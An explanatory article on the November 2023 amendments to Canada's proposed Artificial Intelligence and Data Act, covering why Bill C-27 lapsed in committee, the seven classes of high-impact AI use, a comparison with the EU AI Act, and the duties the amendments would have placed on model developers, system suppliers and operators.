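# The November 2023 Amendments to Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

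## How the amendments reached Parliament and why they never became law

The November 2023 amendments to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) were draft changes to a proposed Canadian law on artificial intelligence. François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, sent them on 28 November 2023 to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU), which was studying the bill that contained the Act. The amendments would have listed seven classes of "high-impact" use, set separate duties for those who build, supply and run AI systems, and given an AI and Data Commissioner powers of its own. The committee never reached the part of the bill that the amendments would have changed, and the bill died when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025.

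### AIDA as tabled in June 2022

The government tabled AIDA on 16 June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022. The first two parts proposed a new privacy law for the private sector and an accompanying tribunal. AIDA was contained in a single clause, clause 39. According to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, AIDA covered private-sector trade in AI systems across provincial or national borders. It did not apply to federal government institutions or to anything under the control of the Minister of National Defence or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies.

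Most of the duties in the Act applied only to "high-impact systems", but the bill left the criteria for identifying those systems to regulations that nobody had yet written.

Canadian Acts commonly authorise the Governor in Council (in practice the federal cabinet) or a minister to make detailed rules, called regulations, on named subjects. Regulations have the force of law, and the government can change them without another vote in Parliament. AIDA relied on them heavily. Cabinet would have set the criteria for high-impact systems, decided what counted as "material harm", which was the trigger for reporting a problem to the Minister, and designed the scheme of administrative fines. It would also have chosen the dates on which the Act came into force.

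Elizabeth May, a Green Party member, raised the objection in a House debate, in a transcript republished by openparliament.ca: "When will we know what the bill means?" Champagne's answer to it, in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #86 for Industry, Science and Technology*, was that detailed laws go out of date. He said Canada's private-sector privacy statute was still useful after 20 years because it rested on broad principles. The comparison is limited because the privacy statute had a working scope from the start, whereas AIDA's main duties could not bind anyone until cabinet decided which systems they covered.

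The bill was also vague about who had to carry out its duties. It placed the main ones on the "person responsible" for a system, meaning anyone who designed, developed, made available for use or managed the operation of the system in the course of cross-border trade. That person had to assess whether the system was high-impact. If it was, they had to identify and reduce the risks, monitor whether their measures worked and notify the Minister of material harm. A laboratory that trained a model and a bank that bought the finished product could both be "responsible" for the same system, and the bill did not divide these duties between them.

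Rick Perkins, the Conservative vice-chair of the committee, concluded from this that an academic could go to jail for up to five years because a company later commercialised their system. The confusion about the ordinary duties was real, but he overstated the danger. According to the Library of Parliament, breaking those duties would have led to fines, which for a company could reach $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater. Prison was possible only for separate offences, such as knowingly using unlawfully obtained personal information to build a system, or releasing a system while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm or being reckless about that risk.

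Two definitions determined which risks a responsible person had to look for. In the Library of Parliament's summary, "harm" meant physical or psychological injury to a person, damage to their property or economic loss. "Biased output" meant AI-generated content, decisions, recommendations or predictions that treated a person adversely, directly or indirectly and without justification, on one or more grounds prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race or sex. The definition excluded output whose purpose and effect were to prevent or reduce a group's disadvantages, so a program that favoured an under-represented group would not have counted as biased.

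Both definitions concern what happens to individuals. Kristen Thomasen, a law professor who spoke for the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF), told the committee that they missed harm to groups. Her example was an eating disorder clinic whose front-line workers voted to unionise and then lost their jobs to a chatbot. The workers' lost wages would count as economic loss, but neither definition would cover the harm to collective action. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) compares the old and new text, and shows that the amendments left the wording of both definitions as it was in the bill of June 2022.

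The bill put the Minister in charge of enforcement, with powers to demand records, order an audit at the company's expense, require changes after the audit and, where there was a serious risk of imminent harm, order a company to stop using a high-impact system. It provided only that the Minister "may" designate a senior official as Commissioner, to whom the Minister could delegate these powers.

### From a promise of amendments to a text

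The House of Commons began debating the bill at second reading in November 2022. The Speaker ruled that members should vote on AIDA separately from the privacy parts. On 24 April 2023, the government won two votes, by 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-27* (2022), the official page on the bill's progress. The House sent the bill to the committee the same day.

Champagne opened the committee's study on 26 September 2023 by announcing eight amendments, three on privacy and five on AI, but he had no text to hand over. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party told him that the changes sounded positive but would not be real until members could see and analyse them. Two days later the committee ordered the production of the amendments.

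The government replied on 3 October with an outline of the areas it meant to change, and explained that officials were still drafting the wording with the Department of Justice. (Some law firms date the outline 4 or 5 October, but Champagne's own later letters say 3 October.) At the next hearing, on 17 October, Perkins complained that the Minister had spoken as if the amendments already existed. He objected, in the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2023), that dozens of witnesses were about to testify on a legal text that the government had already decided to replace. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal member, replied that the outline was more informative than the "legalese" of actual amendments would have been. That may be true for a general reader, but an outline does not help a lawyer whose evidence depends on the exact words of a clause.

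The committee compromised. It wanted the privacy amendments at once but would wait for the AI amendments until its hearings turned to AIDA. Champagne sent the privacy text on 20 October. The letter from his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED, 2023), described the text as a draft that had not yet been through full legal review.

Champagne sent the text of the AIDA amendments, which included a definition of a high-impact system, on 28 November, six weeks after the compromise. It arrived slightly too late for that day's witnesses to use. When the afternoon's hearing began, Perkins was still asking where the text was, and the chair promised to find out. According to the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2023) for that day, Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, then told members that AIDA had no definition of a high-impact system and was "an affront to parliamentary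 sovereignty". Thomasen also criticised the missing definition.

His covering letter, from ISED (2023), grouped the changes into five areas:

- high-impact systems;
- alignment with international definitions and rules;
- obligations across the AI value chain, from developer to operator;
- obligations for general-purpose systems;
- the role of the AI and Data Commissioner.

Champagne also argued in the letter that Parliament should act quickly. If it failed to act, he wrote, AI systems would remain unregulated in Canada "for many more years". Once the technology had spread through society, it would be difficult to change expectations or repair harm already done. He added that an uncertain legal environment would discourage investors.

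### Objections to the process

Critics responded that the amendments had made AIDA a different bill and that the committee should study it as a new one. On 14 December 2023, 12 organisations and 18 individuals argued this in OpenMedia's *Formal request to send AIDA back for full public consultation and redrafting* (2023). The amendments and their explanations were 38 pages long, about the same length as the original Act. Several signatories and other witnesses had already testified, but they had split their few minutes between privacy and a version of AIDA that was now out of date.

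The signatories overstated their complaint when they wrote that no witness had yet been able to comment on the new proposals. Alexandre Shee, an AI company executive, commented on them on 7 December. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, he urges members to pass the Act with more amendments than the Minister had offered. But the complaint was true for most of the people who had testified, since the committee had held ten meetings on the bill before 28 November, according to the parliamentary record.

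The Canadian Chamber of Commerce made a similar complaint on behalf of business. In a letter of 13 February 2024, it counted only five hearings on AIDA since the amendments, and said businesses could testify at one of them, on 7 February. That count of one is doubtful, since the House of Commons' *INDU Committee Meeting* notice for 5 December 2023 lists executives from three technology companies, AlayaCare, AltaML and Gladstone AI. Still, three small firms are a limited sample of the companies AIDA would have regulated, and the Chamber was particularly worried about smaller ones.

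A second civil society letter, dated 24 April 2024, had broader support. Twenty-four organisations and 34 individuals signed the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group's *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back for meaningful public consultation* (2024). They included Amnesty International's English-speaking Canadian section and a large public-sector union, but also the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank, and a marketing trade association. The signatories acknowledged that their objections to the substance of AIDA varied, but they agreed that the government had consulted them poorly or not at all. They also cited the Assembly of First Nations, the national body that represents First Nations, which had told the committee there had been no nation-to-nation consultation.

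These groups asked for different things. The Chamber wanted more hearings and consultation on the bill as it stood, and did not ask the government to withdraw it. LEAF wanted AIDA taken out of Bill C-27 and "wholly revisited", but it also supplied amendments in case the Act went ahead. The December signatories asked the committee to hold separate AIDA hearings, invite witnesses back, and recommend a full redraft after a consultation that ISED would not lead alone. By April the demand was simply to split AIDA from the bill, withdraw it, consult, and reintroduce a new version.

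The Minister's argument about delay was right that Canada had no enforceable AI rules in place. Future of Good's *Human and civil rights groups call for withdrawal of Canada’s AI legislation* noted that in spring 2024 the country had only a voluntary code of conduct, with 23 signatories. Withdrawing the bill was therefore risky, because nobody could promise that a better one would follow soon.

However, passing the bill would not have regulated AI systems straight away. ISED told the same publication that it would develop the regulations and set up the Commissioner's office after royal assent, the last step in making a bill law. Without those regulations, many of the duties would have had little content. A few more months of hearings would have delayed that work by a few months, much less than the years of inaction that Champagne warned would follow if the bill were lost altogether. The Chamber,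 at least, was not asking for the bill to be abandoned.

The government's timing did not help its case. Perkins accused it of leaving the bill untouched for a year before second reading. That was an exaggeration, since debate began less than five months after tabling, but the bill did take ten months to reach the committee. The AI amendments arrived 17 months after the original text.

### Clause-by-clause study

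After the hearings, a committee goes through a bill clause by clause and votes on any amendments its members move. Until then, the Minister's package was a set of draft motions with no legal effect, and a committee member would have had to move each one. The Liberals also needed other members' votes to pass them, since they cast only five of the eleven votes in the committee's recorded divisions.

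This stage began on 8 April 2024. The House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) show that the committee postponed the title and preamble, as is usual, and started on clause 2, which contained the new privacy law. The first amendment replaced "the schedule" with "Schedule 1". In the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2024), Perkins asks whether the change was meant to make room for AIDA's new schedule, and officials tell him the two are unrelated. The amendment passed 6 to 5 after long debate. The chair then congratulated members on finishing "the first of 156 amendments on clause 2", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

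AIDA came 37 clauses later. Masse said at the same meeting that he had wanted the bills separated since he first discussed them with the Minister, and that keeping them together was a political decision. Because they stayed together, AIDA could not advance until the committee had settled its disagreements about privacy.

On 22 May 2024, committee members agreed unanimously on a definition of "sensitive" personal information. Ryan Williams, a Conservative, then moved an amendment to let the Privacy Commissioner impose penalties directly, instead of leaving them to the proposed tribunal. The House of Commons minutes for that day end with the debate unfinished, and the committee was still considering the same amendment on 26 September.

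Much of that September meeting went to other subjects, including a federal clean-technology fund and subsidies for electric vehicle plants. Each side blamed the other for the lack of progress. In April, Liberal and Bloc Québécois members had accused the Conservatives of raising unrelated motions to delay the work. In September, Perkins moved a motion stating that Liberal members had filibustered five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings to block changes that the Privacy Commissioner had recommended. He withdrew it by unanimous consent, and according to the House of Commons minutes, the committee agreed instead to send the Minister a letter urging him to be more cautious in public about its work.

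On 23 September, members agreed to return to the bill on 21 October and to let no other study interrupt it, "unless otherwise determined by the committee", wording that Perkins had added, according to the House of Commons minutes. On 21 October, the committee instead heard witnesses on credit card fees and, on another motion from Perkins, extended that study by at least two meetings, the minutes show.

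The parliamentary record lists no meeting on Bill C-27 after 26 September 2024. The committee was still on clause 2 that day, so it never voted on any of the AIDA amendments in clause 39. The bill was still in committee when the session ended on 6 January 2025, and it never returned to the full House or reached the Senate. Under Canadian parliamentary practice, unfinished government bills lapse when a session ends. The government would have had to introduce a new bill to bring AIDA back, with or without the amendments.

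## Which AI systems the amendments would have covered

Most of AIDA's duties would have applied to high-impact systems. A product would have been a high-impact system if it was an AI system, a company supplied or ran it in the course of trade across a provincial or national border, and at least one of its intended uses fell within the schedule. The schedule, which the amendments would have added to the Act, listed seven classes of high-impact use. General-purpose systems, such as large language models, would have been subject to separate duties that did not depend on the schedule.

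### The definition of an AI system

The bill of June 2022 defined an AI system partly by its technique. As the comparison by Austin and colleagues shows, a system had to act at least partly autonomously and process "data related to human activities" through a genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning "or another technique". Because of the last phrase, the list of techniques did not limit the definition. The words about human activities could have excluded a system that worked only with data such as weather records.

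The amendments removed all of these conditions. ISED's text defined an AI system as a technological system that uses a model to make "inferences in order to generate output", including predictions, recommendations and decisions. ISED explained in Annex B, a guide attached to the Minister's letter, that inference would distinguish AI from other computing. A payroll program that multiplies hours by a wage only applies a formula, whereas a program that predicts which employees will resign infers the answer from a model of past cases.

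ISED wanted a definition close to the one that member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had revised in 2023. The OECD's *What is AI?* describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The definition is deliberately broad and covers models that people build by hand from logical rules as well as models produced by machine learning. The amendments probably had the same reach, because they defined "machine learning model" separately and did not use that narrower term in the definition of an AI system. A credit scorecard whose points an analyst had set by hand might therefore have counted as an AI system. The OECD acknowledged that a definition this broad may need additional criteria in a specific context, and AIDA's schedule would have supplied them.

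The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged the committee to remove "another technique" from the definition, but the Minister's text had already dropped the phrase and was identical to the Chamber's proposed replacement. The Chamber also wanted to centre the definition on software that can learn over time. That would have moved Canada away from the OECD's view that AI systems vary in their ability to adapt after release.

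### Trade across borders

A new section 5.1 limited AIDA's regulatory duties to international and interprovincial trade. These duties would have applied to anyone who made an AI system or a machine learning model available in that trade, or who managed the operations of a system used in it. The amendments dropped design, development and data processing from the regulated activities, so a laboratory could have built and tested a model without having to show compliance, but it would have had to complete several duties before the first release.

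The limit also reflects Canada's constitution, which gives Parliament power over trade and commerce but leaves most employment, health care and local business to the provinces. A hospital that built a scheduling tool and used it only on its own wards would probably have fallen outside AIDA. Sookman objected that this would produce a "scatter gun approach" in health care, with federal rules for some tools and none for those developed within a province. Few commercial products would have been excluded this way, since customers across the country can usually use the same cloud service.

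### The seven classes of use

A system would have been high-impact if at least one of its intended uses "may reasonably be concluded to fall within" one of these classes:

1. Employment: determinations about matters such as recruitment, pay, promotion, training and dismissal.
2. Services to individuals: whether to provide a service to someone, what type to provide, what it costs and whom to serve first.
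3. Biometrics: processing biometric information, such as a face or fingerprint, to identify people or to assess their behaviour or state of mind. The class excluded checks that authenticate people's identity with their consent, such as unlocking a phone.
4. Online content: moderating content on an online communications platform, including a search engine or social media service, or deciding how prominently to present it.
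5. Health care and emergency services, except for uses on humans that appear in the definition of a medical device in the Food and Drugs Act.
6. Courts and administrative bodies: their use of AI in making a determination about an individual who is a party to proceedings before them.
7. Policing: helping a peace officer to enforce the law. The Criminal Code's definition of a peace officer includes police and also, for example, prison guards and customs officers.

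Because of the word "intended", a customer's use of a supplier's system would not always have changed its class. For example, a chatbot would not have become high-impact just because one employer used it to sort job applications. But intent would have been judged objectively, so a supplier that advertised a chatbot to recruiters could not have avoided the employment class with a disclaimer.

ISED said the employment and services classes were meant to prevent discrimination, such as redlining, the practice of withholding services from people because of their neighbourhood. It was also concerned about safety in health care and about the coercive power of the state in courts and policing. It noted that tools for predicting whether an offender will reoffend had reproduced biases in historical data.

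### Systems sold to government

The schedule covered systems used by courts and police, although AIDA did not apply to federal government institutions. The duties for these classes would have fallen on the companies that sold or ran the systems. A company that sold courts in several provinces a tool for predicting reoffending would have had to assess and reduce the tool's risks, while a similar tool that a federal department built for itself would have been outside the Act.

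ISED defended the distinction by arguing that government already has stricter obligations under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Federal institutions also follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal policy of the Treasury Board, which oversees government administration. This only partly answers the objection, because the directive does not bind provincial governments, which run most of Canada's hospitals and many of its police services and courts.

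In a post that Sookman quotes, Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, found the wording of the courts class confusing because it identified "the context rather than the tools as high impact". A legal search engine that a judge consults while writing a decision would arguably have qualified. Scassa suggested covering tools that determine people's rights, entitlements or status instead. This would have defined the class by a tool's effect and excluded most office software.

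### Three cases

A machine-learning model that a bank uses to set interest rates on personal loans in several provinces would have been a high-impact system, because the rate is the cost of a service to an individual. The Act would have applied even if the bank built the model itself and never sold it, because the model makes inferences and the bank runs it in the course of interprovincial trade. The services class would not have covered the same model if the bank used it only for loans to companies. A credit union that built its own model and lent only within one province might have avoided the Act because of section 5.1.

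A social network's spam filter would also have been high-impact. The filter infers whether a post is spam, and the network operates across borders. The amendments did not define content moderation, but the term ordinarily includes removing spam. In Annex B, ISED described the influence of "large online communications platforms", but the schedule set no minimum size, so a small discussion forum with an automated filter could have fallen within the same class as Facebook.

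Although software that looks for tumours in X-rays relates to health care, the health care class would not have covered it, because the class excluded medical-device uses such as diagnosing disease in humans. ISED's reason was that Health Canada already assesses medical devices before they go on sale and monitors them afterwards.

The exclusion was less clear-cut than ISED suggested. It applied only to the health care class, so software that also decided which patients to scan first might still have fallen within the services class. It was also defined by type of use, whether or not Health Canada regulated the product. ISED wanted to cover systems that give health advice directly to Canadians over the internet, but the exclusion could have applied to any of these that diagnosed an illness.

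### How cabinet could have changed the schedule

Under section 36.1, cabinet could have added, changed or deleted a class by regulation. It had to take four factors into account:

- the risk of adverse impacts on the economy, society and individuals, including their health, safety and internationally recognised human rights;
- how severe and extensive those impacts were;
- the social and economic circumstances of the people who might experience them;
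- whether another federal or provincial law already regulated the uses adequately.

In a post on the October outline, Sookman objected that the government offered no criteria for adding classes. He later called these factors a significant improvement, but pointed out that cabinet only had to consider them. Cabinet could therefore have added a use that another law already regulated adequately.

ISED's own comparison supports him on this point. ISED described the fourth factor as comparable to section 93(4) of the Canadian Environmental Protection Act, which forbids cabinet to regulate an aspect of a substance if cabinet believes that another federal law already gives sufficient protection. Section 36.1 contained no such prohibition.

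The Chamber also wanted cabinet to consider the effects on trade and innovation. The first factor mentioned the economy, but it concerned the damage that AI might do, while the Chamber was worried about the cost of regulating it. Business critics paid little attention to the power to delete classes, although a government that disliked the policing class, for instance, could have removed it through the same process.

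### Objections to breadth

Sookman argued that the seven classes were so broad that nobody could tell what the government intended to regulate. A use did not have to create any particular level of risk to appear in the schedule. He wrote that adding the Act's definition of harm as a condition would not have helped much, because that definition also set no minimum and might even include hurt feelings.

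The services class best supports this criticism. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce noted that it could cover home maintenance and entertainment. An AI system that a streaming company used to decide which subscribers to offer a discount would have been in the same class as one that a bank used to decide who gets a mortgage.

The Chamber, however, proposed limiting the class to government services. That would have excluded private lending and insurance, although the same brief recommended focusing on areas such as credit, housing and insurance. A list of essential services would have fitted its argument better.

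The Chamber also proposed restricting the employment class to decisions that no human reviews, which would have left a large gap in coverage. If software ranks 500 applicants and a manager reads only the top 20, the manager makes the final choice, but the software has in effect rejected the other 480.

The Chamber's complaint about biometrics was partly out of date because it quoted the October outline. The Chamber feared that tracking a user's hands with a headset would count as processing information about "behaviour". The November text referred to "the assessment of" a person's behaviour or state of mind, which makes it harder to include a device that only turns hand movements into commands.

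ISED answered the general objection by saying that duties would scale with risk, and that a low-risk use within a class would need only minimal mitigation. Sookman replied that Annex B had no legal effect. The amendments gave ISED's position some support because they allowed regulations to treat categories of AI systems differently. But they did not require regulations to do so, and a company with a harmless system would still have had to do an assessment and keep records.

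Sookman also thought that the breadth of the classes made AIDA vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Provinces regulate much of employment, services and health care. Parliament has used its trade power to pass national laws such as competition law, but Sookman argued that it had never tried to regulate a specific technology found everywhere, such as electricity or the microchip. Without a threshold of harm, the government might have struggled to show why all these uses needed a national law, though no court ever had to decide the question.

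### The dispute over online content

In *Canada Plans to Regulate Search and Social Media Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Michael Geist (2023) was surprised that search results and social media feeds were on the same list as hiring and law enforcement. He was writing about the October outline, but the November wording of this class was almost identical. Geist recalled that during the debate on Bill C-11, an earlier bill on online streaming, the government had insisted that it would not regulate algorithms. He warned that Canada would be an outlier compared with the EU and the United States.

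That is true of AI laws, but the EU regulates content moderation through its Digital Services Act. As Sookman explained, the act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks and undergo independent audits. Canada would have been unusual in using an AI law for this purpose and in applying it to platforms of every size.

ISED argued that biased moderation can silence people. Automated systems may misread minority dialects, for example, or mistake people's accounts of violence they have experienced for promotion of violence. Recommendation systems can also create feedback loops that harm children.

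The Global Network Initiative, which works on free expression and privacy in technology, accepted in its *GNI Statement on the Proposed AIDA Amendments in Canada* (2024) that automated moderation carries risks. But it was concerned that platforms would have to meet regulatory requirements before introducing any moderation tool. This could slow their response to new kinds of abuse. Spam filters, for example, have to keep up with spammers who change their methods quickly.

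The Initiative also warned of overlap with the Online Harms Act, which the government introduced in early 2024 and which would have created its own regulator. Sookman shared the government's concern about harmful content, but thought Parliament should deal with it in a separate law, where it could weigh freedom of expression directly. The Online Harms Act died along with AIDA, but the government returned to a separate law in June 2026 with Bill C-34, which Geist counts as its third attempt at online harms legislation. According to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026), the bill would require social media companies to reduce users' exposure to harmful content and create a digital safety commission to oversee the rules.

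### Harm to groups

The content class also showed that the schedule did not fit the rest of the Act. ISED included these systems because of their cumulative effects on society, and conceded that they might not immediately affect a person's health or livelihood. But the duty to reduce risks covered only "harm" and "biased output", which the Act still defined in terms of individuals. Suppliers also had to assess "adverse impacts", an undefined term that might have included social effects. A social network might therefore have had to record that its ranking system was making public debate more hostile, but not to do anything about it unless regulations required more.

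In a transcript on openparliament.ca, one committee witness said that AI systems misidentify racialised and non-binary people. The witness feared that such technologies would fragment society if they spread without accountability. The definition of biased output could have covered many of these errors, but not the fragmentation of society.

The Canadian Association of Professional Employees, a union, asked the committee to build workers' rights into the high-impact categories. That might have brought more workplace systems under the Act, but a longer schedule would not have solved the problem Thomasen had described. In her example, a chatbot replaced unionised clinic workers. It would probably already have counted as a high-impact health care system, but its supplier would not have had to address the damage to collective action. Section 36.1 had the same weakness, because it let cabinet consider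 effects on society when choosing which uses to regulate but did not change what companies had to prevent.

### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The Chamber told the committee that AIDA's high-impact systems were "materially broader" than the EU's high-risk systems. Melika Carroll of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, made the same claim in the same words, so the two submissions are hardly independent assessments. Much of the Canadian debate also relied on drafts of the EU AI Act. The version that the EU adopted in 2024 gives a more mixed picture:

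| Area | AIDA amendments | EU AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Any determination about employment | Recruitment, working terms, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring |
| Services | Any service to an individual | Essential public services and benefits, credit scoring, and pricing of life and health insurance |
| Biometrics | Identification, and assessment of behaviour or state of mind | Remote identification, sorting by sensitive traits and emotion recognition |
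| Online content | Moderation and ranking | No equivalent, though the list includes systems intended to influence votes |
| Health and emergencies | All health care and emergency services, except medical-device uses | Emergency dispatch and triage, and medical devices that need outside assessment |
| Courts | Any use in making a determination about a party | Help with interpreting facts and law |
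| Police | Any help with law enforcement | Specific tools, such as those for judging evidence |
| Education | No separate class | Admissions, grading and exam monitoring |
| Critical infrastructure | No class | Safety components in traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Migration | No separate class | Border risk assessments, and visa and asylum applications |

The Chamber was right about services and online content, where Canada's classes were much wider than the EU's. But an AI safety system for an electricity grid would have been high-risk in the EU but not covered by AIDA's schedule. The EU also included many of the medical devices that AIDA left to Health Canada.

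The EU Act has the kind of threshold that Canadian critics wanted. A system on its list of high-risk uses can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. A similar clause in AIDA would have answered much of the complaint about breadth without removing whole classes of systems.

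The EU also bans some uses of AI outright, and Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher, told the committee that the amendments had nothing equivalent. Her examples, in the transcript on openparliament.ca, include social scoring, real-time biometric identification, facial recognition databases built from images scraped from the internet, and emotion recognition. The bans the EU adopted are somewhat narrower than her list suggests. Police may use real-time facial recognition in public places in limited circumstances, and the ban on emotion recognition applies only to workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

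AIDA would have allowed a company to sell a social scoring system as long as it met the duties for high-impact systems. The Act's offence of releasing a dangerous system would have applied only if the harm had actually happened. The EU's bans, which include social scoring, have applied since February 2025. In 2026, the EU postponed its rules for the listed high-risk uses from August of that year to December 2027.

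## What developers, suppliers and operators would have had to do

The amendments dropped the single "person responsible" for an AI system. They gave separate duties to people who supply a machine learning model for use in a high-impact system, people who make the finished system available, and people who manage its operations. Suppliers and operators of general-purpose systems would also have had their own duties. A company that had several of these roles would have had to meet the duties of each.

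Companies that sell AI had asked for this change. *Champagne seeks to bring generative tools, social media algorithms into proposed AI law* (Murad Hemmadi, 2023) reported that Cohere and IBM wanted the law to distinguish makers from users, because sellers do not control how customers use their models. In the House of Commons transcript of 7 February 2024, Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services says the amendment reflected her company's comments.

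The roles were not completely clear, because the text did not define "makes available" or "manages the operations". If an employer uses a hiring tool that the supplier runs on its own servers, the employer, the supplier or both might be managing its operations.

The new text replaced all of sections 6 to 12 of the original bill, so AIDA's duty on anonymised data, which was in the old section 6, would have disappeared. Sookman still complained that the amendments did not address the bill's restrictions on anonymised data, which could conflict with its privacy part.

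### A hiring tool, from model to employer

Suppose a laboratory trains a model that scores CVs. A software company builds the model into a hiring tool and sells it to employers in several provinces, and a national retail chain uses the tool to rank applicants. The tool would have been a high-impact system because its intended use falls within the employment class.

Section 9 would have required the laboratory, before it first supplied the model for use in such a system, to have measures governing its training data and measures to identify, assess and reduce the risk of biased output. It might have checked, for example, whether the model gave lower scores to CVs that mentioned a women's sports team. It would also have had to keep records and prepare a model card, a document describing the model for people who build on it. Model cards on Hugging Face, an online repository of open models, list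 a model's intended use, performance and training datasets, according to Hemmadi. Section 9.1 would have required the laboratory to give the card to the software company.

The software company's duties, in sections 10 and 10.1, were broader. Before the first sale, it would have had to:

- assess the adverse impacts of the intended use and of any other reasonably foreseeable use, such as an employer using the scores to decide whom to lay off;
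- adopt measures to reduce the risks of harm and biased output, and test whether they worked;
- include features that let people oversee the tool;
- make sure the tool performed reliably, even in unusual circumstances, such as when an applicant submitted a CV in an unexpected format;
- write an operating manual and give it to every employer that ran the tool.

A company that built its system on a laboratory's model would also have had to make sure that the laboratory had taken the required data and bias measures and produced a model card. ISED wanted this rule to cover models that their makers had never put on the market separately. But a small software company might have struggled to check the work of a much larger laboratory, since section 9.1 would have entitled it only to the model card.

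Fasken's *Bill C-27 Federal Government Releases Amendments to Canada's Proposed AI Law* (2023) pointed out another possible gap. Section 9 covered only machine learning models, although an AI system could probably use other kinds of model. If an expert had written the hiring tool's scoring rules by hand, nobody would have had to prepare a model card.

The retail chain would have had continuing duties under section 11. It would have had to reduce the risks from its own use of the tool, test its safeguards, have people oversee the tool and let users comment on its performance. It would also have had to publish a plain-language description of how it used the tool, what output the tool generated and what safeguards were in place. If it had reason to believe the software company had skipped any of the section 10 duties, it would have had to make sure someone met them.

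Sections 9 to 11 offered less to job applicants, who could have read the description on the website but would not have been entitled to an explanation of their scores or a way to challenge them. The Act did not define "users", and the word may have meant the chain's recruiters rather than the applicants. The public would also have learned less from suppliers. The comparison by Austin and colleagues shows that the 2022 bill required both suppliers and operators of high-impact systems to publish descriptions, but the amendments required only operators to do so.

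In the transcript on openparliament.ca, Alexandre Shee objected that the Act neglected an earlier part of the supply chain, the collection and labelling of data. Section 9 partly addressed this by requiring the laboratory to have measures for data. But a firm that only labelled CVs for the laboratory would have had no duties.

### If the tool caused serious harm

Suppose the chain also uses the tool to hire warehouse staff, and the tool reads an expired forklift licence as a current one. The new driver badly injures a colleague. Once the chain had reasonable grounds to suspect that its use of the tool had led to the injury, directly or indirectly, it would have had to:

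1. assess whether this was actually the case;
2. if so, stop operating the tool until it had put better safeguards in place, such as a manual check of licences;
3. send a report to the Commissioner;
4. notify the Commissioner when the tool resumed operation.

The chain would not have needed the Commissioner's permission to restart. The same steps would have applied if it found that its safeguards against serious harm were ineffective, even if no injury had occurred. ISED explained that this would cover "near misses", in which only luck or outside intervention prevents serious harm.

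The duty to stop operating a system depended on "serious harm" and did not mention biased output, so it was poorly suited to hiring tools, which are more likely to discriminate than to cause physical injury. If a tool systematically rejected older applicants, the businesses responsible for it would have had to reduce the bias, but they could have kept it running unless the applicants' distress or lost income counted as serious harm. The amendments did not define the term, and ISED's examples were death and bodily harm.

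The duty to stop also applied only to operators. If the retail chain discovered a defect, the software company would not have had to warn its other customers unless regulations required it. Still, the duty was new, since the 2022 bill had required only notice to the Minister.

### Changes to a system and accountability frameworks

Companies often modify AI systems after buying them. Under section 10.2, a modified system would have counted as a new one if the change could move its intended use into a different class, alter the risks of harm or biased output from that use, or make existing safeguards less effective. If the retail chain retrained the tool on its own past hiring decisions, it might have introduced new biases. The chain would then have been operating a new high-impact system that nobody had assessed, and would have had to ensure that someone met the section 10 duties.

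The threshold for a new assessment was low. It was enough that a change "could" create "different" risks, not necessarily greater ones. On a literal reading, even an update that replaced one risk with a smaller one might have required a new assessment.

Section 12 would have required suppliers and operators of high-impact and general-purpose systems to maintain a written accountability framework. The framework had to set out staff roles, training, and policies on risk and data. Operators also had to explain how employees should report serious harm. A company had to take its size and the system's risks into account, so a ten-person firm could have written a much shorter document than a bank. Laboratories that supplied only models would not have needed a framework.

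### Open-source models

Sookman argued that the rules on machine learning models would burden "whole ecosystems of developers", including individual researchers and open-source projects. Volunteers who build a model together may have no organisation to keep records or pay for legal advice.

But section 9 applied only to a model made available "for incorporation into a high-impact system", as Sookman himself acknowledged. A researcher who published a model for identifying birds would not have had to do anything. The condition was less likely to exempt someone who released a model for reading CVs, or a flexible language model that employers were likely to build into hiring tools. The amendments included no test for determining a model's purpose if its developer had not specified a use.

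The rules might also have affected open-source developers indirectly. The software company in the example had to make sure that a model card and data measures existed, so it might have avoided free models that lacked them. Sookman was therefore right that the rules could discourage the use of open models, but he exaggerated how many developers they would have bound directly.

### General-purpose systems

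The amendments defined a general-purpose system as one designed for use in many fields and for many purposes, including some that its developers had not considered, or designed to be adapted for such use. ChatGPT is one example. ISED justified separate duties for these systems by citing the scale at which they operate and their potential to spread disinformation.

Section 7, which resembled section 10, would have applied to general-purpose systems. Before first making one available, the supplier would have had to adopt measures for the data used to develop it, assess the adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use, reduce the risks of harm and biased output, test its safeguards and include features for human oversight. A chatbot's foreseeable uses range from homework to medical questions and fraud, so its assessment could have been very large.

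The supplier of a general-purpose system would also have needed a qualified third party to assess its compliance. Section 10 did not require this for high-impact systems, so a company selling a general writing assistant would have needed an outside assessor, while a company selling a hiring tool would not. ISED did not explain the difference in Annex B. Section 10 did require high-impact systems to perform reliably, a requirement that section 7 did not apply to general-purpose systems.

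Section 8 would have required suppliers to give users a plain-language description of the system's abilities, limits and risks, or to publish it if the system was open to the public. Under section 8.1, a substantially changed system would have counted as a new one, much as with high-impact systems. Operators would have had to monitor risks, provide human oversight and follow the same steps after serious harm. ISED argued that oversight had to continue because companies encourage people to use these systems in ways nobody has anticipated.

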